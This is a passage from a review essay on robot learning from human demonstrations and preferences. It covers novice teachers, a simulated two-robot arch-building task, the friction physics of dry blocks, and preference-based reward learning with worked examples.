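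On the bridge task, a person could choose placements by clicking on the grid, so the interface would hardly be an obstacle. It could easily be one if the person had to steer both arms by joystick.

### Knowing a solution and completing it

A person can understand the goal and have full control of the robot but still not know how to reach the goal. User studies rarely measure this difficulty because they tend to use everyday tasks, such as picking up a peg or a cube.

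In the restocking task in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, by Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), a robot has to move a carton of milk or yoghurt from a box to a shelf. While the carton is in the box, the robot can only grasp it from above, but it can't fit the carton onto the shelf when holding it that way. The teacher therefore has to get the robot to put the carton down on a table and grasp it again from the side. Sixteen people taught this task, nine of whom had never interacted with a robot. In about 5% of the attempts to teach it in one go, the person skipped the table and tried to shelve the carton directly. In about 2%, they put the carton down somewhere that made it impossible to continue.

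These rates are low even though the puzzle is easy, since anyone can see that a hand above the carton won't fit under the next shelf. Mistakes are harder to spot when building an arch, because a placement may look sound and stand firmly yet leave no way to finish. A novice also has no obvious way to recognise the states that Vallat and colleagues found, in which only one action led to success.

Even a builder who knows a solution has to carry it out without a slip. As with a clone's mistakes, the risk adds up over a long task. If slips are independent, the chances of completing the structure are:

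| Success per placement | 8 placements | 20 placements |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 82% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |
| 80% | 17% | 1.2% |

A builder who gets 95% of placements right would need about 84 attempts to record 30 complete structures of 20 blocks, and one who gets 80% right would need about 2,600. To complete nine in ten structures, a builder would have to get 99.5% of placements right. The calculation is rough, because a real builder may repeat the same misjudgement or learn from a collapse.

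Most of this difficulty comes from having to start again after each mistake. If a simulator restores the structure as it was before the bad placement, a builder who places each block correctly 80% of the time needs an average of 25 placements to finish 20 blocks. If the builder has to start again instead, the average is about 430.

Ajanović and colleagues tested a similar idea on a physical robot. Participants taught the carton task both in one continuous movement and in segments of their own choosing. With segments, they could let the robot repeat what it had learned and then demonstrate only what came next. One participant said this let them "save my work". Errors occurred in 76% of whole-task attempts and 55% of attempts with segments. However, gripper malfunctions affected 37% of the whole-task attempts, so not all the errors were the teachers' fault. Ten people did better with segments,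 five did better without them and one did equally well, but the overall difference in scores was not statistically significant.

An undo button helps much less when the builder doesn't know a solution. It makes trial and error quick as long as a bad placement fails at once. But if the problem appears only three blocks later and each block has 20 options, the builder may have to try up to 8,000 continuations before realising that the earlier placement was wrong.

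### Dividing a long task into reusable parts

A robot that can repeat one long demonstration may still be useless for a slightly different job. Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, asked people to teach a robot arm with a scoop to mix soil for plants. Suppose the recipe is one scoop of sand and one of manure. A person could demonstrate it in three ways:

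1. Record the whole recipe as one movement. The robot can then make that recipe, or multiples of it, but nothing else.
2. Record "scoop and pour sand" and "scoop and pour manure" separately. The robot can combine these into any recipe, as long as the pots stay where they were.
3. Record scooping and pouring separately as well. The robot can then also cope when someone moves a pot.

The robot used a planning program that arranges such parts, or *sub-tasks*, into a sequence that reaches a goal. For this to work in general, the robot's contact with objects should change at most once within a sub-task. The researchers tested the effect of this division by giving the robot ten recipes and layouts, seven of them new. The robot completed three with demonstrations of whole recipes, seven with scooping and pouring combined, and all ten with the finest division.

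In their first study, only 10 of 28 participants used any sub-tasks without prompting. More people divided the task when the recipe was long and repetitive, or when it was varied. After the participants received written instructions, with cooking eggs as an example, 24 of the 28 divided the task, but only 7 divided it finely enough for the robot to handle pots that had been moved. Most still taught scooping and pouring as one unit, although they had been told that the robot could not deal with two objects in the same movement.

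A second study tested other kinds of help on 24 people, who all first taught the robot without any. Half then watched a video of an expert teaching a different task, touching blocks in a certain order, and 25% of them then divided the soil task adequately. The other half saw what the robot would do with demonstrations like theirs after someone had moved the bowl and the sand, and 58% of them succeeded. Finally, everyone watched an expert teach part of the soil task, and all 24 succeeded. Gopalan and colleagues found this discouraging, because nobody can make a video for every task a household might want to teach.

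However, everyone saw the expert video last, after two attempts of their own, so practice may have contributed. In a third study, *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*, Moorman, Singh and colleagues (2023) examined practice directly. They had 28 new participants teach four kinds of task in one three-hour session, in varying order: packing a box, setting a table, mixing soil and dispensing medicine. After each task, participants watched how an expert divided it, then moved on to a kind of task they had not yet seen taught. Participants divided tasks better after the first one and took less time to teach.

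The researchers compared these people's work on the soil task with that of the earlier group, who had watched the expert teach it. Those who did the soil task in the first round did significantly worse than the earlier group. Those who did it in the second or fourth round did as well, to within 10% of the maximum score, and the result for the third round was inconclusive. On average only seven people did the soil task in each round, so these comparisons are uncertain, but they suggest that people can learn the principle from other tasks, although the practice included expert videos as well as teaching the robot. Participants' previous experience of teaching people was not significantly linked to how well they divided the tasks.

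Some robotics researchers whom Moorman and colleagues consulted objected that the method makes people adopt the robot's way of thinking. A more capable robot would find the useful parts in whatever demonstration it received. How hard a task is to demonstrate therefore depends partly on the learning program, and better programs may remove this difficulty without training the teacher.

The simulated bridge task already mostly avoids this problem, because every demonstration consists of separate placements. The problem would return if someone recorded the whole construction as one continuous movement of two arms.

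### Demonstrations that a learner can use

A person can succeed at a task every time and still teach it poorly. The clearest evidence comes from *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), in which Sena and Howard asked 36 workers who sorted plants at a horticultural site to teach a robot to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. After five minutes of practice, the workers guided the robot's arm by hand and could give as many demonstrations as they wanted within 15 minutes.

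The researchers divided the share of positions the robot had learned by the number of demonstrations, and called the result teaching efficiency. Two demonstrations that taught the robot 47 of the 100 positions would score 23.5%. The workers made three kinds of mistake:

- Some demonstrations were wrong, for example because the person picked a different plant from the one they had chosen.
- Some parts of the tray had no demonstration near enough for the robot to learn from.
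- Some demonstrations repeated what the robot already knew.

The last two happen when the teacher misjudges what the robot has learned. To correct this, one group watched the robot try the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration. Their average efficiency was 23.5%, compared with 12.8% for people who saw no attempts until they had finished teaching, 13.9% for those who saw the robot repeat their last demonstration and 15.3% for those who chose the test positions themselves. Repeating the teaching over three sessions made no reliable difference on its own. The workers knew how to sort plants, but they needed well-chosen tests to find out what the robot had not learned.

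Sena and Howard were concerned with *where* to demonstrate. How to move matters too, even when every demonstration succeeds. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) tested this first without any people. They wrote scripts that made a simulated robot grasp an object or insert a peg, always successfully. In one set of demonstrations, the path, the angle of the gripper and the timing were all consistent. In each of the others, one of these varied. They then trained diffusion policies on 30 demonstrations at a time and measured how often the policies succeeded:

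| Demonstrations | Grasping | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| All consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Varied path | 10% | 12.5% |
| Varied gripper angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Varied timing | 2.5% | 0% |

Variation in how the demonstrator responded to the same kinds of situations reduced success by an average of 70 percentage points. Demonstrations should still cover a range of situations, and even the consistent ones did, because the robot started from random positions in every set. Even for a diffusion policy, 30 demonstrations spread over many ways of doing a task probably include too few examples of each. Sun and colleagues chose 30 because it was the smallest number that reliably gave good results with their learner, and the difference might shrink with more data.

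How good a demonstration is also depends on what the learner can observe. The mug study trained two kinds of policy on the novices' demonstrations. One took as input a cloud of points on the surfaces of objects, and the other took points on the robot's fingertips and joints. Demonstrations from people whose display emphasised the thumb and index finger led to the lowest success rate of the three displays with the first kind of policy (46.3%) and the highest with the second (57.3%). The display that gave novices the most successes was therefore not always the best for training.

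An unskilled builder is likely to vary in all these ways. But the bridge simulation has no paths, gripper angles or timing, so the builder can vary only in the choice of placements. They might start a wide arch from the left on one attempt and from the right on the next, or change plans halfway. As with the plant tray, they might also record ten narrow bridges without noticing that the learner still has no example of a wide one.

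### Training people to teach

Sun and colleagues used their simulation results to train people. Twenty people with no knowledge of robotics wore headsets that showed a virtual robot gripper, and moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips aligned with it. This made the interface easy to use, and the researchers used a physical robot to check that every recorded demonstration worked. They assigned ten people to guided practice and ten to unguided practice, and each person practised grasping and lifting a prism 90 times.

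For the guided group, the headset also showed:

- a tube around the recommended path, with movement inside it in green and outside it in red
- the surfaces to grasp, and whether the gripper's angle was acceptable
- a bar that turned red if the hand moved too fast

Each participant then gave 30 new demonstrations of each task without the guides. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set and ran each policy ten times on the physical robot.

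| Task | Guided group, before → after | Unguided group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the prism | 14% → 75% | 17% → 15% |
| Lifting a cube | 22% → 91% | 22% → 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl, in order | not tested → 55% | not tested → 0% |

Across the prism and the cube, the guided group finished an average of 63 percentage points ahead of the unguided group. Nobody in either group had practised with the cube between the two tests, so the skill wasn't limited to one object. The guided group's movements had also become much more consistent. The typical difference between two of their grasps of the prism fell from about 19 degrees to about 4, while the unguided group's stayed at about 21. All the unguided group's recordings had worked on the robot, so failed demonstrations don't explain their low scores.

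Both groups returned about two months later and taught new tasks without further practice or guides. One task was to reach around an obstacle, with 30 demonstrations past the left side and 30 past the right. Policies from the guided group succeeded 48.5% of the time and used both routes, compared with 24.5% for the other group. The other task was to grasp five kinds of fruit, and the guided group's policies averaged 84.6% against 45.6% for the other group. The obstacle result shows that people can teach two different solutions to a task if they demonstrate each one consistently and often enough.

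Ten other novices received general warnings about speed, collisions and impossible movements while they recorded their demonstrations. Their policies succeeded 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with the two objects. The two kinds of help differed in content as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't show that training people before recording is better than helping them during it. The difference may instead come from advising people on what this particular learner needs.

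The result is limited mainly because experts designed the guides for one robot and one learning program, and tested the demonstrations on the same program. A different learner might need something else. Each group also had only ten people.

Earlier work from the same laboratory supports the general finding on simpler tasks. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, ran two experiments with 32 novices each, one in simulation and one with a small physical robot. Participants taught reaching movements by choosing what the robot should do from a series of positions. The trained group then saw arrows showing how each choice differed from the best one. The headline improvement of 78.83% was measured in this group's last round with the arrows still visible. Once the arrows were removed, the group's error in simulation was 51% lower than at the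 start, and 50% lower for a movement they hadn't trained on. Zhu and colleagues tested this only within the same session. Most people in the untrained group experimented with the direction of their actions but never thought to adjust the size.

### How much of "untrained" can training fix?

Practice without informative feedback did little to help the plant sorters or the novices with the prism. People improved when the feedback included information about the learner that they couldn't see. Within a few hours, they could divide new tasks properly, and after 90 guided repetitions they could move consistently enough for a robot to learn from them.

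Arch-builders face a different difficulty, and none of these studies trained anyone to judge how simulated blocks will behave. Unguided practice may work better for arch-builders, because they can see at once that something was wrong when an arch collapses. The novices with the prism got no such signal, since their own demonstrations always succeeded. But a collapse doesn't show which placement caused it, and good performance on narrow bridges might not carry over to wide ones.

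Guided training needs a source of correct answers. The arrows that Zhu and colleagues showed required a known right answer, and the headset guides required an expert who knew how to grasp the objects. Training an arch-builder the same way would require a person or program that already knew which placements were sound, and that person or program could demonstrate the arch directly. Training novices would be worthwhile only if it prepared them for arches that the expert hadn't solved.

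Most of this evidence comes from small groups in laboratories, and the studies of dividing tasks mainly involved college students. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that will test training and feedback with people who care for older adults, over up to three visits to a home-like setting. The paper reports no results.

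Premise 2 is plausible for someone using the simulator for the first time. It is much weaker as a reason to give up on demonstrations altogether, because an engineer doesn't have to recruit a beginner. Sun and colleagues trained each of their policies on one person's demonstrations, usually 30 per task. If a wide arch needed a similar number, one builder could spend a day learning how the blocks behave, then record all the demonstrations, using an undo button to avoid starting again after a mistake. The premise would still hold if the arch remained too hard even for a practised builder.

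## Building structures in simulation as a hard case

Even a practised builder might still find the arch too hard if nobody can learn its physics from a screen. El Amrani never had anyone try to build it, but the claim can be checked indirectly. The simulator's designer documented how its blocks behave, and other researchers have recorded people building in other simulations.

### Taking turns to hold the bridge

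El Amrani took over the bridge task from Vallat and colleagues with few changes. Once both robots are holding a block, each turn goes as follows:

1. The robot that placed its block earlier lets go.
2. The structure now has to stand with only the latest block held.
3. The free robot places a new block against the latest one and holds it there.

The robots then swap roles. An attempt fails as soon as the structure collapses or a new block overlaps something already there.

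Each block therefore has to extend the bridge and leave the previous block safe to release. Vallat and colleagues gave each robot its own learning program. The programs learned to keep out of each other's way but never bridged the gaps that require this alternation. A single program controlling both robots did bridge them. A human demonstrator, like the single program, would choose every placement for both robots.

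The obvious first moves can be wrong. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Assembly of a Spanning Structure* (Vallat, 2023), the master's thesis behind that work, describes a gap three triangles wide that becomes impossible to bridge if the agent puts a block on the edge of each support, although a gap of five requires those same moves. The agent succeeded less often with gaps of three and four than with a gap of five, because finishing the narrower bridges required giving up an immediate reward. A person who had just learned to bridge a gap of five could easily make the same mistake on a narrower one.

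### Why half an arch falls down

For the simulator to count a structure as stable, the forces on each block must cancel out, and so must their turning effects. At each end of a contact between two blocks, the surfaces press together with a force N, and friction adds a force F along the surface. These have to satisfy

N ≥ 0 and |F| ≤ μN,

where μ is the friction coefficient. The first condition means that blocks can push each other but never pull, because there is no mortar. The second means that a joint resists sliding only in proportion to how hard its surfaces press together. The simulator uses linear programming to search for forces that satisfy all these conditions at once. If there are none, the structure collapses.

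Half an arch fails because of the first condition. Once it extends far enough over the gap, its weight tips it downwards about the lowest point where it touches its support. Only a pull at the top of the joint could stop this, and dry blocks can't pull on each other. Once the other half is in place, the two halves lean against each other and press every joint together.

Builders normally hold up the two halves of an arch with scaffolding until they meet, which adds material and labour costs. *Three Cooperative Robotic Fabrication Methods for the Scaffold-Free Construction* (2021) describes ways for two or three robots to build a brick arch while supporting the unfinished part themselves. In the EPFL simulation, a robot can push or pull the block it holds in any direction, but it can't stop the block from twisting. Vallat ruled out twisting forces because they are hard to control on real robots.

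### How friction changes the plan

El Amrani set the friction coefficient to 0.7 and compared this to sticking the blocks together with mortar. At 0.5, the robots first have to build a small tower at each support to keep the bridge from slipping off, and the towers must be taller if friction is lower still.

A simplified example shows why a tower helps. Suppose one end of a bridge presses down on its support with a force of 10 and pushes outwards with a force of 6. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, friction can resist an outward push of up to 7, so the bridge holds. With a coefficient of 0.5, it can resist only 5, so the bridge slips. If a tower of extra blocks adds a weight of 3 at that point, the downward force rises to 13, friction can resist 6.5, and the bridge holds again.

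The comparison with mortar overstates the effect of friction, though. Vallat gives 0.7 as a typical friction coefficient for real buildings, and mortar can also resist being pulled apart, which friction cannot. In one of Vallat's experiments at 0.7, an agent learned to lay a straight row of blocks across gaps up to four triangles wide. The same row failed on wider gaps because there was too little friction with the ground to stop it from sliding, as mortar would have done.

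Still, a friction coefficient of 0.7 is the easier setting. With hexagons alone and a coefficient of 0.5, Vallat's agents never bridged the widest gaps, which needed a supporting pillar. Someone who doesn't know the pillar is needed has no obvious reason to build it, since it uses up blocks without extending the structure towards the other side. El Amrani argues that people find the effect of friction hard to grasp, but ran every experiment at 0.7, where it causes less trouble. The argument would be stronger for the version with towers, which the project left for future work.

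### What a person at a screen can't feel

Someone building with real blocks can feel how heavy they are and whether a joint is starting to slip, and can see a loose structure wobble before it falls. The simulator gives none of this feedback because it calculates only whether the forces balance, not how the blocks move. An arch that is barely stable therefore looks the same as a solid one until the next placement brings it down.

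Vallat found the simulator's results "sometimes counter-intuitive" and cut a set of wooden blocks to check them. The blocks leaned against a sloping board, with magnets to hold them in place. They could reproduce every structure that the simulator classified as stable, and some that it classified as unstable. Real blocks can balance corner to corner, and a real hand can keep a block from twisting, but the simulator allows neither. A demonstrator with experience of real blocks, such as a mason, could therefore be overconfident and choose placements that would work on a building site but fail in the simulator.

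A better display could replace some of the missing sensations. Vallat's simulator can already draw the forces as arrows and colour each block according to the load on it. After a collapse, it can mark the joints that failed. To find them, it adds imaginary glue and penalises its use a million times as heavily as ordinary force, so the calculation uses glue only where nothing else would hold the structure up. Thick red arrows then show where the structure needed glue.

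This would help a beginner see whether an arch slipped or tipped over, but not necessarily which earlier decision caused the failure. A fair test of El Amrani's claim would compare beginners who see these arrows with beginners who see only the blocks.

### People rebuilding towers

McCarthy and Fan (2020), in *Rapid policy updating in human physical construction*, come closest to measuring how well untrained people build under simulated gravity. They recruited 105 people online and showed them the silhouettes of eight towers, each based on a stable arrangement of 8 to 16 rectangular blocks. Participants had 60 seconds to fill in each silhouette with blocks. Gravity acted after every block was placed, so a careless placement could bring down a single block or the whole tower.

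Each person built four of the towers four times and the other four twice, for a total of 2,520 attempts across all participants. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1, based on how much of the silhouette the person filled and how much of their structure stayed inside it. The average score rose by about 0.08 between the first and last attempts at a tower.

People improved as much on the towers they built twice as on those they built four times, so they had apparently learned something general about building with these blocks rather than memorising particular towers. They learned this in at most 24 minutes of building.

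Participants also changed their approach more after a poor attempt, and different people's solutions became more alike over time. This similarity should help a learner that copies them, since Sun and colleagues found that inconsistent demonstrations can ruin a policy even when every demonstration succeeds.

An arch is harder to build than the study's towers in at least two ways. Participants saw a silhouette of the finished tower, whereas someone building an arch has to invent the shape. A tower can also stand by itself while it grows, but a wide arch needs a robot to hold it until the last block is in place. The scores measure resemblance to the silhouette, so they don't record how often a tower fell. Still, the study is some evidence that beginners can cope with simulated physics and would soon improve.

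### Knocking over the tower at the last moment

People can also fail when they know exactly what to build. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, recorded 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm stacking six blocks. The demonstrator wore a virtual-reality headset and guided the gripper with a handheld controller. The researchers rejected more than half of the demonstrations they made because the tower fell when the gripper released a block.

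Stacking six blocks in a straight tower needs no explanation, and the program specified where each block should go. The hard part was releasing the blocks cleanly with a virtual gripper. El Amrani addresses the opposite problem, where the person can put a block anywhere but doesn't know where it should go. The bridge simulator doesn't model the movement of releasing a block.

The recordings that Nair and colleagues rejected added to the work of collecting demonstrations, but the 100 they kept were still useful. The learner received these, some of which still included dropped blocks, and also practised the task. During practice, training gave it extra encouragement to copy a demonstrated action, but only when it estimated that the action was better than its own choice. In another version, some practice attempts started from half-built towers in the recordings. The table compares the success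 rates of these methods with those of cloning and of practice alone.

| Tower | Reward | Cloning | Practice alone | Demonstrations and practice | With half-built starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | Finished tower only | 65% | 0% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 blocks | Finished tower only | 1% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 blocks | Each block in place | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 6 blocks | Each block in place | not tested | not tested | 4% | 32% |

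The six-block results are uncertain because they come from a single training run per method, but for smaller towers the advantage of combining demonstrations with practice is too large to be luck. Practice alone failed because the robot almost never grasped a block by accident. Imperfect demonstrations were enough to solve that problem, and with practice the robot then did much better than cloning did with the same recordings. However, these recordings ended with a finished tower, and a novice demonstrating how to build an arch might not finish it.

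### When the players are practised and the blocks stay put

People can demonstrate some simulated building tasks without much difficulty. The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 included a task in the video game Minecraft in which an agent had to build a house in a village, in the style of the existing houses and without damaging them. Competitors received a written description and a large collection of recordings of people doing the task, but no reward function. Human judges then watched pairs of attempts and chose the better one, and a rating system similar to those used in chess turned their choices into scores.

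A house takes much longer to build than a small bridge, yet the organisers had no trouble finding people who could do it. Minecraft players already know the controls, and most blocks stay where the player puts them, even with nothing underneath. A roof stays up, for example, after the player removes the temporary pillar used to build it. A misplaced block takes a few seconds to fix, whereas in the bridge task it may end the attempt. The length of a task therefore matters less to a demonstrator than experience and the chance to correct mistakes.

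The contests also separate two reasons for avoiding a hand-written reward that the arch example tends to combine: success may be hard to define, or the task may be hard to carry out. A player can easily build a house that fits in with its village, but it is hard to define numerically what makes it fit in. Success is easy to define for the arch, where the supposed difficulty is in building it.

Even with plentiful demonstrations, house-building was hard to learn with the methods of the time, and none of the submitted agents came close to the human players. These results are several years old and don't show what current agents can do.

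### Learning to build without a demonstrator

By 2026, robots could learn harder building tasks from rewards alone. In *Learning to Build*, Wang, Kirschner and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach target points with square and trapezoidal blocks while avoiding obstacles. The agent had no blueprint, so it had to work out whether a task needed a column, an arch or something else. In one task, it used a counterweight so that the structure could lean out far enough to reach the target.

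Each point in the building area has a value, which is highest at the targets and falls off smoothly with distance. The agent's reward for placing a block is the sum of the values the block covers, minus a small penalty for its size. This encourages the agent to build towards the targets with few blocks. Wang and colleagues trained the agent five times on 15 tasks, and by the end of training it solved 13 or 14 of them on average. They chose one version that solved all 15 and tested it with a real robot arm.

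That robot completed 12 of the 14 tasks it attempted, 10 of them on the first try. A camera checked where each block had landed, and the agent used this to choose the next placement. In two tasks this led to a different structure from the one in the simulation, and both stood. One task failed because the gripper had no room to place a block, and the other because small placement errors added up until the agent could no longer correct them. The researchers didn't attempt the remaining task because its structure was only just stable in theory.

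Before each move, the program removed every placement that would make the structure unstable, so the agent didn't have to judge friction when it chose from the rest. El Amrani's untrained person lacks this help, but a human demonstrator could have it if the screen showed only the stable placements. That would remove most of the difficulty El Amrani describes, though the person would still have to plan ahead, because a stable placement can lead to a dead end.

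These tasks were also easier than the EPFL arch because the agent never had to rely on a temporary support. There was only one robot arm, so the structure had to stand by itself after every block.

In *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments*, Vallat, Kamgarpour and Parascho (2026) returned to arches that need two robots, this time in three dimensions. Their agent chooses which of several wedge-shaped blocks to add and exactly where to put it. Its reward is proportional to how much of a target strip on the ground the new block covers, and it loses 1 if the structure collapses.

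The agent learned to build arches with much less friction than El Amrani's. For a test with real robots, the researchers trained it with a friction coefficient of only 0.15. The shape of the blocks helps explain why this worked. In an arch of wedges, each joint can tilt so that the force passes almost straight through it, and little friction is needed. The surfaces of hexagons on a triangular grid can face in only a few directions, so a structure made of them needs more friction. The original task is therefore unintuitive partly because of the choice of blocks, and a person might find an arch of wedges easier to understand.

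In the real-world test, one robot placed 3D-printed blocks while the other provided temporary support. After each placement, a camera measured where the blocks were, and the agent adjusted its next move. The finished arch was straighter than one the robots built from a fixed plan. In simulation, the researchers also forced the agent to make two unplanned placements, and it compensated so well that the result was almost unchanged.

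Neither project needed a person to build anything or to compare attempts, but someone still had to design the rewards. That was feasible because the goals were geometric, such as reaching a point or covering a strip. A reward would be much harder to write for an arch that also has to look good or feel safe to walk on.

Duan and Zou (2023), in *Learning from demonstrations*, made the opposite choice for a construction robot that installs tiles. The demonstrator wore a virtual-reality headset that tracked their bare hand, and a simulated robot arm followed the hand's movements. The robot learned first by cloning and then by a combination of GAIL and ordinary reinforcement learning. With 60 demonstrations, the best version installed the tile in 97 of 100 attempts. With reinforcement learning alone, the robot never picked up the tile, because it learned to stay away rather than risk knocking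 it down.

The number of demonstrations had an erratic effect. Ten gave an 82% success rate, while 20 led to complete failure, which suggests that chance played a large part in individual training runs. The task also tested only some of the skills needed to build an arch, because it is obvious where a tile should go and the tile doesn't have to support the next one.

The arch might suit demonstrations better than El Amrani assumed. A year earlier, Vallat had ended a thesis on the same task by recommending methods that learn from few examples, such as imitation learning, because reinforcement learning uses so much energy. The demonstrator wouldn't have to be human, since the simulator's rules are known and a program can search for a sequence of placements that works. A simple search that Wang and colleagues used for comparison solved 14 of their 15 tasks. It examined more than four times as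 many structures as the trained agent, but that matters little if the search runs only once to record examples for a learner to copy.

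## Comparing attempts instead of demonstrating

Someone who can't build an arch may still be able to tell a better arch from a worse one. This is the third premise of El Amrani's argument, and preference-based reward learning relies on it.

### From choices to a reward

Christiano and colleagues gave the method its modern form in 2017. It repeats four steps:

1. The current policy attempts the task many times, and the program records the attempts.
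2. The program shows a person pairs of recordings. The person picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to answer.
3. The program fits a reward function to the answers.
4. The policy trains on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the process returns to step 1.

Step 3 needs a model of how a reward leads to a choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

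P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

P(1 ≻ 2) is the probability that the person prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2, and R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two attempts. The probability depends only on R₁ − R₂. It is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. This is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with two trajectories to choose from.

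The program adjusts the reward function to minimise

loss = −Σ [μ log P(1 ≻ 2) + (1 − μ) log P(2 ≻ 1)],

where the sum runs over all the compared pairs, and μ is 1 if the person preferred the first attempt, 0 if they preferred the second and ½ for a tie.

The novice whose bridges collapsed seven times in ten shows what this changes. From that person's demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL inferred a weight of −0.56 on completing the bridge. Suppose the same person now watches recordings, and prefers the short bridge to the collapse in nine comparisons out of ten and to the longer bridge in seven out of ten. The short and longer bridges differ by two blocks:

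ln(7/3) = 0.847 = (3 − 5) × w_blocks, so w_blocks = −0.42.

The short bridge and the collapse differ by one completion and two blocks:

ln(9/1) = 2.197 = w_completed + 2 × w_blocks, so w_completed = 2.197 + 0.847 = +3.04.

These weights are close to those inferred from the skilled builder's demonstrations (+3.20 and −0.63). The calculation now depends only on the novice's judgement, so the novice's clumsiness no longer affects it.

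Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips rather than score them, because people compare more consistently than they score. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, since people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious. On simulated robot tasks, about 700 human answers usually taught an agent nearly as well as the true reward did. Atari games took 5,500 answers, with more mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

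### The EPFL experiment

El Amrani applied this method to gaps of one to seven triangle-widths, starting from random weights on the six hand-made features. A full run had 20 rounds of 1,000 practice episodes each and used 400 comparisons in total.

El Amrani first tested the method with a program answering in place of a person. The program always preferred the attempt that scored higher on the reward Vallat and colleagues had tuned by hand, so the learned weights should have approached the hand-tuned ones. The last column of the table comes from a separate run with a human rater, which technical problems stopped after 11 rounds.

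| Feature | Hand-tuned | Program as rater, start | Program as rater, 20 rounds | Human rater, 11 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block placed | −0.74 | −2.80 | −0.84 | +0.41 |
| Sides closer together | −0.14 | +3.46 | +0.74 | +0.76 |
| Bridge stands | +4.46 | +0.51 | +3.44 | +3.07 |
| Collapse or collision | −2.54 | −1.37 | −2.80 | −3.78 |
| New contact surfaces | −0.49 | +1.22 | −0.18 | −1.25 |
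| New opposing sides | −0.54 | −1.01 | −0.36 | +0.78 |

When the program was the rater, all six weights moved towards the hand-tuned values, and five ended with the right sign. Some were still changing when the run ended.

El Amrani then trained agents on each learned reward and tested them on all seven gap sizes. In these tests, the agents always chose the placement they rated best.

| Source of the reward | Success rate | Average score on the hand-tuned reward |
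|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 100% | 6.03 |
| Program as rater, six features | 100% | 6.17 |
| Program as rater, neural network | 0% | −1.32 |
| Human rater, six features | 100% | 5.00 |

Some differences between the agents don't appear in greedy play. During training, when the agents chose partly at random, the one with the hand-tuned reward reached about 90% on the two widest gaps, while the one that learned from the program's preferences reached only about 60%. The agent with the human-derived reward did slightly better than the program-trained one on wide gaps but worse on narrow ones.

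The neural network had to learn from the grid which properties of a structure matter. El Amrani suspects it needed far more training, but its run had already taken more than five days, about twice as long as the run with six features. Success therefore depended on features someone had already designed. Two of these recorded whether the bridge stood and whether anything had collapsed, so the rater only had to teach the agent how much each feature should count, not what a bridge was.

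El Amrani ran most of the tests only once and advises caution about the results. The experiment suggests that a person's choices can replace the hand-tuning of six weights. But it didn't include a cloned policy or IRL, so it doesn't show that preferences work better than demonstrations. A few demonstrations might have been enough to find the same weights, since Abbeel and Ng's algorithm estimated 64 weights from a handful of demonstrations on a simple grid.

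### Can people judge an arch they can't build?

An untrained person who can't tell which placement will hold may not be able to tell which of two structures is sounder either. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, acknowledges that the algorithm performs only as well as the rater's intuition about what looks right.

The rater doesn't have to predict which bridge will fall, because the simulator shows it. But when only one bridge falls, the simulation could settle the comparison without a rater, so a person is needed only when both stand or both fall. If both stand, the person can prefer the neater one. If both fall, the person has to decide which was closer to becoming a bridge, and a poor grasp of friction matters again, since one well-placed block may be a better start than six that can't be extended into a bridge.

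Early in El Amrani's run with a human rater, the rater often had to compare two failed attempts. The rater tended to prefer the more elaborate structure, even when several of its blocks were in nonsensical positions. El Amrani thinks this is partly why the learned reward gave a bonus for placing blocks and for creating opposing sides, both of which the hand-tuned reward penalised.

With the weights in the table, a block that creates one new contact surface and one opposing side without bringing the two sides closer lowers the hand-tuned reward by 1.77 but the human-derived reward by only 0.06. If the block does bring the sides closer, it lowers the hand-tuned reward by 1.91 but raises the human-derived one by 0.70. An agent with the human-derived reward therefore has little reason to keep a small bridge simple, which fits its weaker results on narrow gaps.

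The rater may not be entirely to blame. After every training step, El Amrani's program added the same constant to all six weights so that they summed to zero. The penalties for collapses and contact surfaces came to −5.03, so the other four weights had to total about +5.03. The weight on a standing bridge was 3.07, which meant the remaining three had to total about 1.96, whatever the rater thought of those features. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the predicted preferences between clips of equal length. But adding a constant to every weight can affect them, because it changes the reward for some placements more than for others.

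Preferring elaborate failed attempts isn't necessarily a mistake either. An agent that drops its first block every time has to learn to build something before it can build a bridge, and the raters in Enduro helped their agent by rewarding partial progress. The bonus becomes harmful if it persists after it stops being useful. Both suspicious weights were falling when the human run stopped, so later answers might have corrected them.

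People also judge by appearance. In the five-volunteer study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the screen showed each attempt's true score as a guide for close calls. The paper gives an example of a kind of comparison in which most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring attempt because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Such preferences may be a good reason to ask people, if the written score misses something they care about, but they are a bad sign if the awkward-looking behavior is what makes the attempt work.

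El Amrani's experiment doesn't settle whether beginners can judge arches. It appears to have had a single human rater, who was probably not a beginner, since El Amrani mentions waiting for the rater to return to the office.

### How much each answer is worth

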